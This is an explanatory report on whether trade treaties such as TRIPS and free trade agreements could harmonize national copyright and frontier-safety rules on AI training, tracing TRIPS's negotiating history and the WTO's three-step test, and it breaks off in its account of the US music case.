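# Can trade and treaty machinery harmonize national rules on AI training?

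## How national rules on AI training differ, and what trade bodies can do about it

AI training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, by running large amounts of data through it. Developers usually copy that data, and much of it is text, images and music that someone owns. Countries differ on two kinds of rules that affect training. Copyright rules determine whether developers may copy works for training without the owner's permission. Newer safety rules impose duties on companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

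The World Trade Organization (WTO) has required its members to protect authors' copyright since 1995, under its Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS). A government that thinks another member falls short can bring a case. No WTO agreement deals with the safety of AI models. Even so, some lawyers and policymakers see TRIPS, or a treaty modeled on it, as a way to harmonize national rules.

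A company in California might plan to train a model on several billion web pages, using 2 × 10^26 computing operations, and sell it everywhere. It could rent data centres in Japan, Singapore, Germany, Virginia or Australia and produce the same model, but the rules on copying the pages would differ. In Japan it could probably copy them without asking anyone. In Singapore it could do so if it had lawful access to them. In Germany it would have to leave out every page whose owner had objected in the proper form. In Virginia it would copy the pages without knowing whether this was legal, and perhaps learn the answer from a court years later. In Australia it would need licences.

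Companies can locate an activity where the rules are loosest and sell the product elsewhere, which lawyers call jurisdictional arbitrage. This is possible with copyright because it is territorial, meaning that the law of the country where the copying happens generally decides whether it was lawful. But developers copy works when they collect them, when they clean and store them, and during training. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, cites the US Copyright Office's view that both building a dataset and training on it involve the right of reproduction. A company that wants to rely on Japanese law therefore has to do all of its copying in Japan, not just rent processors there for the last stage. It is unclear how many developers do this.

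### Copyright rules on training data

Japan has the most permissive statute. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets anyone, including companies, use works for information analysis without consent, and owners cannot opt out, as Wolters Kluwer's *From TRIPS to Training Data* explains. The use must not involve "enjoying" the expression in the work, as a person does when reading a novel. Extracting statistical patterns from the novel does not count as enjoyment. The article also excludes uses that would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs considers training a model in order to reproduce the expression of particular works to fall outside the exception.

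Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis, whether commercial or not. The developer must have lawful access to the work, so the exception does not cover a developer who bypasses a paywall. But the Act voids contract terms that would exclude the exception, including those in a publisher's terms of service.

The European Union has two text-and-data-mining exceptions, which allow people to copy works to analyse them by computer. Article 3 of its 2019 copyright directive covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that do scientific research. Article 4 covers everyone and every purpose, but owners can opt out by reserving their rights. The European Commission's 2016 proposal contained nothing like Article 4, which emerged from later negotiations. National courts have since disagreed about what counts as an opt-out. Rosati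 reports that courts in Amsterdam and Hungary looked for one in robots.txt, a file that websites use to instruct automated crawlers, while a Hamburg court thought a sentence in ordinary language was enough. It is also unsettled whether the owner must prove that the opt-out was valid or the developer must prove that it was not.

It is also unclear how much of AI training these exceptions cover. Rosati argues that text and data mining may be only part of training. A Munich court took a similar view in November 2025, when it held that the exception did not cover song lyrics that a model had memorised. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training counts as reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 covers it. Mazzi and Di Lazzaro, in *A Comparative Framework For AI Regulatory Policy*, expect the answer to have effects well beyond that case. In March 2026 the European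 Parliament voted by 460 to 71 for a non-binding resolution calling for a register of works used in training and a compulsory payment scheme.

The United States has no specific exception for AI training and relies on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case, weighing among other things the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In 2025 trial courts reached different results. A judge in Delaware ruled in February against ROSS Intelligence, a legal-search start-up. In June two federal judges in California ruled for developers on training itself, though for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the judge found training on books highly transformative but held that fair use did not cover the company's library of pirated copies, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the judge found for Meta largely because the authors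 had brought too little evidence of harm to their market, and warned that better-prepared plaintiffs might often win.

On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania held that ROSS's AI training was not fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS had trained its search engine on about 25,000 legal memos, whose writers had drawn many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters sells through its Westlaw service. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

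Commentators disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the rights holders' reading, while *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) attacks the decision as a disservice to fair use. The facts favour a narrow reading. ROSS's system returned passages from judicial opinions and generated no text, and the company's whole business was to replace the product whose headnotes it had used. A developer of a general chatbot is in a different position, at least until a plaintiff shows that the chatbot replaces the plaintiff's works. The California rulings therefore still stand alongside this one, and more than fifty other cases were pending in US federal courts in March 2026.

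Some governments have considered a copyright exception for commercial AI training and rejected it. Australia ruled one out in October 2025. Britain allows text and data mining only for non-commercial research. Ministers announced a broader exception in 2022 but dropped it in 2023 for lack of support. A further consultation in 2024 and 2025 drew over 11,500 responses, with prominent artists among the opponents. In India, a government committee proposed a compulsory licence in December 2025 that would allow training but require developers to pay royalties.

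Sag and Yu (2025), in *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training*, think national rules differ less than they appear to. They find that countries with very different legal traditions are converging on allowing training without permission in some circumstances. They attribute this to the principle that copyright protects expression but not ideas, to competition over AI, and to legislators' habit of choosing a middle path. Rosati surveys much of the same law and concludes that no exception or open-ended defence fully covers unlicensed training, so developers will end up buying licences. Mazzi and Di Lazzaro looked at more than twenty jurisdictions and found many of them cautious and only a few as open as Japan and Singapore.

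These findings conflict less than they seem to. Countries can all allow AI training in "some circumstances" yet differ on which ones, and those differences are what a developer choosing a data centre cares about. Since Sag and Yu wrote, Australia's refusal and the ROSS ruling have both gone against their forecast.

### Safety rules on frontier development

The safety rules sort models by the computation used to train them, a rough stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on its model, publish a summary of the training content and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright holders' opt-outs. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must also test it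 adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

In the United States, the states acted first. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and much of the same language, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which New York defines as a material contribution to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Illinois followed in July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation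 bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Its law also requires independent audits. These laws mostly require developers to write down and publish their safety practices and to report accidents.

| Law | Threshold | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations for the heavier duties | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Applies to general-purpose models since August 2025 |
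| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | 72 hours | $3 million for later violations | Signed July 2026 |

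Congress has passed no law of this kind, and its members have argued mainly about whether a federal law should displace state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a narrower attempt from June 2026, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. It would mainly have displaced laws in California, New York and Illinois.

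The two representatives introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July, and it was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a developer when catastrophe is imminent (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on their own text, which would create a duty of care, override state law and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

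China's rules apply based on whether a company offers a service to the public, not on the size of its training run. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China to use lawfully sourced training data and respect intellectual property. Companies whose services can sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public.

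For the company in the example, the choice of data centre therefore matters much less for safety rules than for copyright. The EU's duties apply to models sold in the EU, and New York's cover models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so the company cannot avoid them by training in Japan. It would have to stay out of those markets or keep its computation under the threshold. But a country with large data centres and no frontier law puts no check of its own on what happens there before a model goes on sale, when a thief might steal the model or its developers might lose control of it.

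### How the WTO works

The WTO is a set of agreements among governments, with a small secretariat and a procedure for settling disputes. Members make new rules by consensus, which means no member present at the meeting formally objects. Any one of the 166 members can therefore hold up a new agreement on AI training.

The agreements share two principles. National treatment forbids a member to treat foreigners worse than its own people, and most-favoured-nation treatment forbids it to favour one foreign country over another. Under TRIPS, both protect owners of intellectual property. If Japan promised American authors an opt-out from Article 30-4, it would have to offer the same to authors from every other member. But if Japan lets developers copy Japanese and foreign novels on equal terms, foreign novelists have no complaint under national treatment.

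Wolters Kluwer's commentary suggests that the European Parliament's plan to apply EU copyright law to models trained abroad directly engages the national-treatment rule in TRIPS. That seems doubtful, because the rule protects right holders and the complaint would come from developers. The WTO's services agreement, which the commentary also mentions, fits a developer's complaint better, though its national-treatment rule binds members only in the sectors they have listed.

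If American publishers believed that Japan's copyright exception was too broad, they would have to persuade Washington to act, because only governments can bring WTO disputes. The United States would then ask Japan for consultations. If sixty days of talks failed, it could request a panel, normally of three people, to hear the case first. Japan could delay the panel only once. The panel would decide whether Japan's law breaches TRIPS, above all the three-step test, the treaty's limit on copyright exceptions. WTO members adopt the panel's report unless every one of them, including the winner, opposes it.

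Either side may instead appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal that has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. If Japan ultimately lost, it would get a reasonable period to change its law, with about fifteen months as the guideline. If it failed to do so, the two governments could agree on compensation, usually better market access for the winner. Without a deal, the United States could ask permission to retaliate by suspending its own obligations to Japan, to a value equal to the harm (called "nullification or impairment" in the treaty). Retaliation should start in the field of the breach, but a complainant that finds this impracticable or ineffective can retaliate in another field, which is called cross-retaliation.

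The treaty's time limits allow two months for consultations, up to twelve from the creation of the panel to a final ruling after appeal, and then fifteen for compliance. That makes 29 months before any penalty, and real cases often take longer. The remedies also apply only going forward, so Japan would owe nothing for past copying, and a developer that had trained a model there in the meantime would keep it.

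Nobody could bring a WTO case against a country for letting companies train frontier models without safety precautions, because no WTO agreement requires them.

### How TRIPS absorbs the Berne Convention

Most of the copyright law in TRIPS comes from the Berne Convention of 1886, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) now administers. Berne gives authors the exclusive right to authorise reproduction of their works "in any manner or form", which is broad enough to cover copies made for training. It also forbids members to make protection depend on formalities such as registration, so scholars debate whether the EU's opt-out is compatible with it. Enforcement was weak, although governments could take each other to the International Court of Justice, because none ever did.

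Article 9 of TRIPS requires every WTO member to comply with Articles 1 to 21 of the Berne Convention and its appendix, even if the member has not joined Berne. The only exception is moral rights, such as the author's right to object to a distortion of the work. Because TRIPS obligations fall under the WTO's dispute procedure, a government can challenge a breach of Berne's rules on copying before a panel and, in the end, punish it with trade sanctions. Berne already had a version of the three-step test for exceptions to the reproduction right, and Article 13 of TRIPS extended it to exclusive rights in general.

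TRIPS also extends copyright to expressions but not to ideas, procedures or methods of operation. Sag and Yu's argument for convergence relies on this principle because, on their account, a model that learns only patterns takes nothing that copyright protects. The WTO's least-developed members need not apply most of TRIPS until July 2034. Few of them have data centres fit for frontier training, so the exemption has little practical effect for now.

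### Identical rules and minimum standards

Harmonization can mean that every country adopts the same rule, or that all accept a minimum standard that national law may exceed but not fall below.

Identical copyright rules would remove the reason to move training, but governments have so far chosen different ones. Either Japan would have to give copyright owners an opt-out or the EU would have to abolish its own, and Australia would have to accept an exception it has just refused. The 166 WTO members would then have to reach consensus. Courts could still interpret an identical text differently, as those in Amsterdam and Hamburg have done with the opt-out clause in a single EU directive. The EU at least has a common court to settle such questions.

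TRIPS sets minimum standards. Its first article lets members protect authors more than the treaty requires, so TRIPS can only tighten the loosest laws. If a panel ruled against Japan's exception, Japan would have to narrow it, but nobody could use TRIPS to make Australia create one. A developer in Sydney would still gain by training in a country that gives authors only the minimum protection. TRIPS can reduce that gain, but how much depends on how strictly the three-step test limits exceptions for AI training, which no panel has yet decided.

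AI safety has no existing treaty standard to interpret, so governments would have to write a minimum standard themselves. They would have to agree on which models it covers before agreeing on the duties. A threshold of 10^26 training operations would match the American state laws and leave the EU free to keep its stricter threshold of 10^25. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would then have heavier duties in the EU and none under the treaty. The standard would also have to be enforced everywhere with enough computing power to train such models, since a developer needs only one willing host country to avoid it.

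The debate over federal AI law in the United States involves the same choice between a uniform standard and a minimum one. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want the uniform standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A federal minimum would instead let New York keep its 72-hour deadline while other states allowed fifteen days. Congress can impose either one on the states by statute, but WTO members have to agree to be bound.

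## The case for trade treaties: how TRIPS brought national laws closer together

In the late 1980s about fifty countries, including India, Brazil and Argentina, refused to grant patents on medicines. The governments of these three defended the policy as a way to keep drugs cheap. By 2005 all three granted such patents because TRIPS required it. This is the best evidence that a trade treaty can harmonize domestic law. Governments with strong objections rewrote statutes that had nothing to do with tariffs, and they have mostly kept the new ones.

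### How governments made TRIPS

Rich countries first tried to raise standards at WIPO. Between 1980 and 1984 its members met four times to revise the Paris Convention, which covers patents and trademarks roughly as Berne covers copyright. Developing countries wanted more freedom to license patents without the owner's consent, rich countries wanted stronger patents, and the talks ended without agreement. Efforts to revise Berne also failed. According to legalanthology.ch's *The TRIPS Negotiations*, these failures led governments to move the subject to the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO.

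The change of forum mattered because a WIPO conference dealt only with intellectual property. A country that imported nearly all its patented goods had no reason to pay more for them, and the other delegates could offer it nothing in return. Trade negotiators could offer market access. Making a benefit in one field depend on a commitment in another is called linkage, and TRIPS is its most ambitious use so far.

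Companies pushed hard for the move. In 1986 about a dozen large American firms, including Pfizer and IBM, formed the Intellectual Property Committee, which then recruited business federations in Europe and Japan. In 1988 the three groups produced a draft legal text. Watal (2025), who negotiated for India, recalls in *WTO TRIPS Agreement* that the draft was very close to the agreement governments eventually signed. Watal contrasts the draft with the narrower idea that the talks concerned trade in counterfeit goods, a subject governments had first discussed in the GATT in 1978 and 1979.

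In the 1980s the United States made tariff preferences for developing countries depend on their intellectual property laws, and it used Section 301, the statute that lets it penalise foreign trade practices, against governments that resisted. In October 1988 it put 100% tariffs on $39 million of Brazilian goods because Brazil would not patent medicines. This pressure gave the targeted countries a reason to want a treaty, under which a panel would at least hear both sides before anyone imposed a penalty. In *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Taubman and Watal, 2015), a collection of negotiators' recollections, the Argentine negotiator Antonio Trombetta describes unilateral pressure as a spur to bring such disputes under multilateral rules.

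Trade ministers launched the Uruguay Round of negotiations at Punta del Este in September 1986. They agreed to discuss the "trade-related aspects" of intellectual property, a phrase so vague that governments spent the first phase of the talks arguing over what it covered. India maintained until April 1989 that the phrase did not cover the content of patent or copyright law. By December 1991 the negotiators had settled most of the text.

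Developing countries accepted TRIPS partly because they wanted concessions in other parts of the round. Argentina sought better markets for its farm exports, although it feared that patents would make medicines more expensive. Brazil's negotiator, Piragibe Tarragô, describes a shift from "staunch opposition" to "somewhat hesitant acceptance", made in the hope of gains elsewhere. Asian exporters wanted to sell more clothing. Since 1974 the Multi-Fibre Arrangement had let rich countries set quotas on cloth and garments from poorer ones. Rich countries agreed to abolish the quotas over ten years and to cut their farm tariffs by an average of 36% over six. The textile schedule let importing countries delay the change for 49% of the trade until the last day, 1 January 2005, the same day India had to start patenting medicines.

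Mogens Peter Carl, who led the European Commission's team, rejects the view that TRIPS was a barter and says reasoned argument about public policy drove the talks. That may be true of much of the drafting, but Argentina and Brazil were giving something up, and their negotiators describe something closer to a barter.

The negotiators also made it hard for governments to reject TRIPS. Earlier GATT rounds had produced optional side agreements, which most developing countries did not sign. The Uruguay Round was a single undertaking, meaning that a government had to accept all the main agreements, including TRIPS, or stay out of the WTO. The United States and the European Communities then withdrew from the old GATT, so a country that stayed out would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

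Critics call this coercion, and the facts make it hard to disagree. Defenders of TRIPS make three replies. Adrian Otten, a senior official in the GATT secretariat, says that rich countries' disputes with each other were sometimes harder to settle than those between rich and poor countries. Developing countries also won concessions in the text, including a clause on compulsory licences (government permission to use a patent without the owner's consent) that does not limit the grounds for granting them. And A.V. Ganesan, who negotiated for India and lost most of what he asked for, now thinks TRIPS may be "a blessing in disguise" because it reassures foreign investors. These accounts come from people recalling their own work at the WTO's invitation, so they deserve a little less weight.

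The coercion is consistent with the claim that linkage works, and it shows that linkage needs a rich market whose government cares enough about the subject to threaten to close it. Taubman and Watal themselves doubt that the same commercial and political conditions will recur.

### The four working parts

The minimum standards in TRIPS are detailed. Members must grant patents in all fields of technology, for at least twenty years from the filing date. They must protect computer programs as literary works, and protect databases whose selection or arrangement is original. Many members have promised more than this in later trade agreements, which lawyers call "TRIPS-plus", as Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller describe in *Charting the Course*.

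The protections in those later deals spread further than their signatories may intend. The most-favoured-nation rule in TRIPS, unlike those in the WTO's agreements on goods and services, has no general exception for new free trade agreements, so a member must give every other member the extra protection it promises one partner. This mechanism only raises protection. A bilateral promise to allow more copying for AI training would not bind other countries, and it would still have to comply with TRIPS.

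The agreement also covers enforcement, which earlier treaties had left almost entirely to governments. Twenty-one articles deal with courts, customs and police. Judges must have the power to order injunctions, damages and the seizure of infringing goods, and states must punish wilful copyright piracy on a commercial scale as a crime. Article 43 requires that courts be able to order a party to hand over evidence it controls, once the other side has produced what it reasonably can. This could matter for AI training, because an author who suspects that a developer copied her novels usually cannot see the training data. However, TRIPS does not oblige a state to spend more on enforcing intellectual property than on enforcing other laws.

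Governments had different amounts of time to comply:

| Group | Original deadline | Later extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | January 1996 | None |
| Developing countries | January 2000 | None |
| Developing countries, for products they had not previously patented, such as medicines | January 2005 | None |
| Least-developed countries | January 2006 | July 2013, July 2021, July 2034 |
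| Least-developed countries, for medicines | January 2006 | January 2016, January 2033 |

The fourth part is the WTO's binding dispute procedure. Developing countries resisted it because they feared losing exports of cloth or sugar if they breached patent rules. Adrian Macey, who negotiated for New Zealand and helped draft the compromise, finds it ironic that WTO adjudicators have since authorised several developing countries to cross-retaliate against rich ones.

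### What changed in national law

Roberto Azevêdo, then head of the WTO, said in 2015 that the largest changes had come in developing economies, according to tralac's *20 years on negotiators reflect on breakthrough talks* (2015). By that year, the intellectual property laws that members had sent the WTO ran to more than 4,500 documents. That count indicates how much governments legislated, but not how similar their laws became.

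The economists Juan Ginarte and Walter Park built an index that scores each country's patent law from 0 to 5, based on what the law covers, how long patents last, how owners can lose or enforce them, and which treaties the country has joined. The average across 122 countries rose from about 2.6 in 1995 to 3.3 in 2005. India went from 1.2 to 3.8, Brazil from 1.5 to 3.6, and China, which joined the WTO in 2001, from 2.1 to 4.1. The United States stayed at 4.9, so its gap with India shrank from 3.7 points to 1.1.

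Not all of this is due to TRIPS. The index measures statutes, not how courts and patent offices apply them, and a country earns a fifth of a point just for joining TRIPS. Some governments were also changing their laws for other reasons. China began to patent medicines in 1993, after a deal with the United States, and Mexico rewrote its law in 1991 while it prepared for free trade with the United States. Brazil passed its new patent law in 1996, years before it had to. India shows the effect of TRIPS most clearly. It resisted American pressure through the 1990s, lost a WTO case, and introduced patents on medicines on the last day TRIPS allowed.

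Rich countries had to legislate too. The United States changed its patent term from seventeen years after grant to twenty years after filing. In 1996 it also restored copyright in many foreign works that had fallen into the public domain there.

TRIPS changed copyright less than patents because Berne had already brought copyright laws closer together. Jagdish Sagar, India's copyright negotiator, explains that Indian protection was already high because India had films, music and software of its own to sell. India and the United States were mostly allies on copyright. The patent figures show that trade linkage can overcome resistance, but they are a weak guide to copyright and AI training because there was less resistance to overcome in copyright, the field that bears directly on training data.

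Harmonization was also slow. More than eighteen years passed between Punta del Este and India's first patents on medicines. An AI negotiation that opened in 2027 and kept the same pace would reach its last big developing country in 2045. Negotiators could set shorter deadlines, and a government can publish a safety reporting rule faster than it can build a patent office. But reaching agreement on TRIPS required long transition periods, and the countries that most needed persuading got the most time.

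The poorest WTO members have won three general extensions of their deadline to comply with TRIPS, and the latest runs 28 years past the original date. Some did not use the extra time. In 2002 a group of mostly French-speaking African states, many of them least-developed, brought in a shared patent law that met TRIPS standards well before they had to. A country that wanted to host frontier data centres would probably also ask for a grace period before AI training rules applied to it, and unlike most least-developed countries in 1995, it might gain something by using it.

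The gains from these changes were uneven. In 2006 the economists Shubham Chaudhuri, Pinelopi Goldberg and Panle Jia estimated that patents on fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics, would have cost India about $305 million a year, mostly through higher prices and fewer choices for patients. Foreign drug companies would have gained less than $20 million. Defenders answer that companies may not launch a drug at all where they cannot patent it. Margaret Kyle and Yi Qian found some support for this in data from sixty countries, where a new drug was less likely to reach the market without a patent. Both findings can be true, but neither helps a government explain to its patients why it signed.

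That pressure reached a crisis over AIDS medicines. In November 2001 the WTO's ministers, meeting in Doha, declared that TRIPS should not stop members from protecting public health. The Doha Declaration confirmed that each government may grant compulsory licences and decide on what grounds. In 2007 Brazil used a compulsory licence to import a cheaper version of the AIDS drug efavirenz. The ministers also promised help for countries that cannot make drugs, a promise that led in 2017 to the only amendment TRIPS has had.

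National laws still differ within the minimum standards that TRIPS sets. India refuses patents on new forms of a known drug unless they work better, and in 2013 its Supreme Court used that rule to reject Novartis's patent on the cancer drug Glivec. American officials have complained about the rule for years, but no government has challenged it at the WTO. Supporters of TRIPS see this flexibility as a strength. Taubman argues that the agreement lasted because it left room for domestic policy, and several negotiators credit "constructive ambiguity", wording that each side could read in its own way.

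National rules on AI training diverge over exceptions to copyright, where TRIPS leaves countries room to differ. The agreement covers authors' rights in some detail but, beyond the three-step test, has very little on the exceptions a country may make. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) states that TRIPS gives no specific guidance on using copyrighted works for training, and that members may choose their own solutions so long as they meet their obligations. Japan, Singapore, the EU and Australia have all been bound by TRIPS since the 1990s and have taken four different approaches.

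### AI clauses in today's trade agreements

Few people expect the WTO's members to reopen TRIPS. Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller write that the text has had no substantial update for digital technology and that renegotiating it seems impossible in present geopolitics. Free trade agreements are the obvious substitute because they need as few as two governments. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, call them "the only viable mechanism to harmonize AI regulation". They think a global AI treaty is improbable because the United States, the EU and China have different ideas of what regulation is for.

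So far these agreements contain little about AI. The WTO found that 2% of trade and digital economy agreements had an explicit AI provision as of September 2025. Li and Tanita (2025), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, examined the five that had dedicated AI clauses as of November 2023. All five involve Singapore, the United Kingdom or New Zealand. The clauses are 150 to 350 words long, and none defines AI.

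The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in June 2020, encourages its members to promote ethical AI frameworks and consider principles such as transparency and fairness. The 2022 agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore goes furthest, covering exchanges of information on laws and enforcement, a risk-based approach to regulation, and joint work on technical standards. But the commitments use the verbs "recognise", "promote" and "endeavour", so a government that did nothing would not be in breach.

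Other researchers report much larger numbers because they count rules that affect AI without mentioning it. *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) examines 16 agreements covering 50 countries for rules on five subjects: privacy, cross-border data flows, public access to government data, the location of computers, and domestic data infrastructure. It scores each rule from 1 to 5 on its form, its place in the agreement and the strength of its wording. The agreements averaged 30 points out of a possible 75. *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* (Sisto and van der Marel) counts a wider set of rules, including those on customs duties for digital products and on trade secrets.

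| Count by | What it includes | Number found | How much is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Tanita | Clauses dedicated to AI | 5 agreements | None |
| Kushe and Mugdha | Agreements that provide for AI "to some extent" | 18 agreements | Very little |
| Khorana and Mahate | Five kinds of data rule | 16 agreements | 10 of 16 clauses on data flows |
| Sisto and van der Marel | Data, digital customs duties, intellectual property and new AI issues | 537 provisions in 137 agreements | 60% of provisions |

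The binding rules have the least to do with AI itself, and even some of those are weaker than they look. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a pact among fifteen Asian and Pacific countries, forbids its members to block business data from crossing borders, but its footnotes let each government decide when a restriction is necessary. Researchers also disagree about which clauses bind. Khorana and Mahate treat the data-flow clauses in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement and the Australia–Singapore agreement as non-binding, while Li and Tanita class both as binding. Li and Tanita add that the Partnership Agreement excludes its data-flow clause from dispute settlement, so its members could not enforce the clause even if it is binding.

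The binding data rules are more important for AI training because they make it harder for a government to control where training happens. They stop governments from requiring companies to keep data in the country or use local computers. This would help a developer that wanted to gather text in one country and process it in another with looser copyright law. Most of the rules contain exceptions for legitimate public policy. According to Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller, few agreements specify how their digital rules relate to their intellectual property chapter, but in those that do, the intellectual property chapter usually prevails.

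They also point out that 22 of the 432 agreements they track forbid governments to demand a program's source code as a condition of allowing its sale, and that 21 of those clauses are binding. Depending on how a panel read it, such a clause might make it harder for a safety regulator to inspect an AI system before allowing it on the market. The strongest language they quote on copyright exceptions comes from the trans-Pacific agreement known as the CPTPP, whose members "shall endeavor" to balance the interests of owners and users, a standard that would not help anyone choose between the Japanese and Australian rules.

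The advocates have better evidence that such rules spread by governments copying each other. The passage recognising the importance of AI in the Korea–Singapore agreement is identical to the one in the Australia–Singapore agreement. Khorana and Mahate find that a small group of countries, mainly around the Pacific and in Europe, write templates that others then adopt, often with softer wording. A template on AI training could spread the same way, but it would have many countries left to reach. About three-quarters of the world's countries have signed none of the 16 agreements, and few have joined one for the first time since 2022. The United States, which wrote much of the earlier template for intellectual property, has turned to bilateral tariff deals since 2025.

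Non-binding clauses may still have some effect. Sisto and van der Marel estimate that binding provisions are associated with about 13% more trade in sectors that use AI heavily, and non-binding ones with about 12%. They suggest that cooperation on standards reduces friction even when nobody can enforce it. But their study measures trade, and two countries can trade more AI services after signing a cooperation clause without bringing their copyright laws any closer together.

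Kushe and Mugdha accept that the present clauses are too weak and propose stronger ones. Each agreement would define terms such as "training data" and "high-risk AI system" in an annex that a joint committee could amend. Every promise to "endeavour" would have a date by which it had to become binding. Governments would notify each other of AI safety incidents and serious model failures, and would get cross-border access to the audit logs of high-risk systems. The amendable annex is an improvement on TRIPS, which took until 2017 to change a single provision.

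The duty to report incidents looks like the easiest of these to agree on, since the EU, California, New York and Illinois already require developers to report serious ones to their own authorities. Nothing on the list would settle whether a developer needs permission to copy a novel, or what precautions it must take while training a frontier model.

Kushe and Mugdha want agreements to secure affordable, non-discriminatory access to computing power and advance notice of export controls on chips. These benefits could play the part textiles played in the Uruguay Round, since many countries would make large concessions to get them. Kushe and Mugdha, however, offer them to all signatories unconditionally. To use them as the Uruguay Round's negotiators used textile quotas, a government would have to make them depend on the other side's rules for AI training, and only a few governments control enough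 chips to try.

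## What WTO panels decided about the three-step test

Article 13 of TRIPS contains the three-step test for copyright exceptions. Governments may make exceptions only in "certain special cases". An exception must leave the "normal exploitation" of a work undisturbed, and it must not "unreasonably prejudice" the right holder's legitimate interests.

A WTO panel has applied Article 13 to a copyright exception only once, in a 2000 report on music played in American bars and shops. Earlier that year, another panel had applied a similar clause to Canadian patent law. Nobody appealed either report, so the Appellate Body never reviewed them. Most of what lawyers know about the test's meaning at the WTO comes from these two reports.

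### Photocopiers in Stockholm

The Berne Convention contained no general right of reproduction until its members met in Stockholm in 1967 to revise it. The hard part was finding wording that would allow exceptions to the new right. The Swedish officials and staff of the body that later became WIPO who had prepared the proposals thought authors should keep every form of exploitation that had, or was likely to acquire, considerable economic or practical importance. They also thought it futile to expect countries to give up many of their existing exceptions for public and cultural purposes.

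The Stockholm conference adopted Article 9(2), which lets countries permit reproduction in certain special cases, provided that it does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The revision's substantive provisions never took effect on their own, but governments included them in the Paris revision of 1971, which TRIPS incorporates.

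The WTO's *United States* (2000), the panel report in the music case, quotes the committee that adopted the clause. The committee used photocopying as an example and said a government should first ask whether the copying conflicts with normal exploitation. Making a very large number of copies may conflict with it, and then the law may not permit the copying at all. If companies make a rather large number of copies for their own use, the law may allow it without the author's consent as long as the companies pay fairly. If someone makes a few copies, particularly for private or scientific use, the law may allow it for free.

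Payment can make the harm to authors reasonable, but it cannot justify copying that conflicts with normal exploitation. This matters for any plan to let AI developers copy works and pay royalties later. The committee did not say how many copies count as "very large" or "rather large".

The TRIPS negotiators reused most of this wording, but under Berne countries may "permit" copying, while under TRIPS members "shall confine" their exceptions. The EU later argued from this difference that TRIPS was meant to narrow existing exceptions. TRIPS also replaces Berne's "author" with "right holder", so the interests of a publisher that has bought the rights count as well.

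In 1996 governments repeated the test in the WIPO Copyright Treaty. They added an agreed statement that countries may extend existing exceptions into the digital environment and devise new ones suited to it. The treaty was not yet in force when the panel in the music case wrote its report, but the panel was willing to use it as a guide to reading TRIPS.

### Music in American bars and shops

In the United States, songwriters and music publishers usually license their music through collecting societies, the largest of which are ASCAP and BMI. The societies charge bars, restaurants and shops for playing music in public and pass the money on to rights holders, including foreign songwriters. The Berne Convention gives authors a separate right over broadcasts that a business plays to the public through loudspeakers, even if the radio station has already paid.

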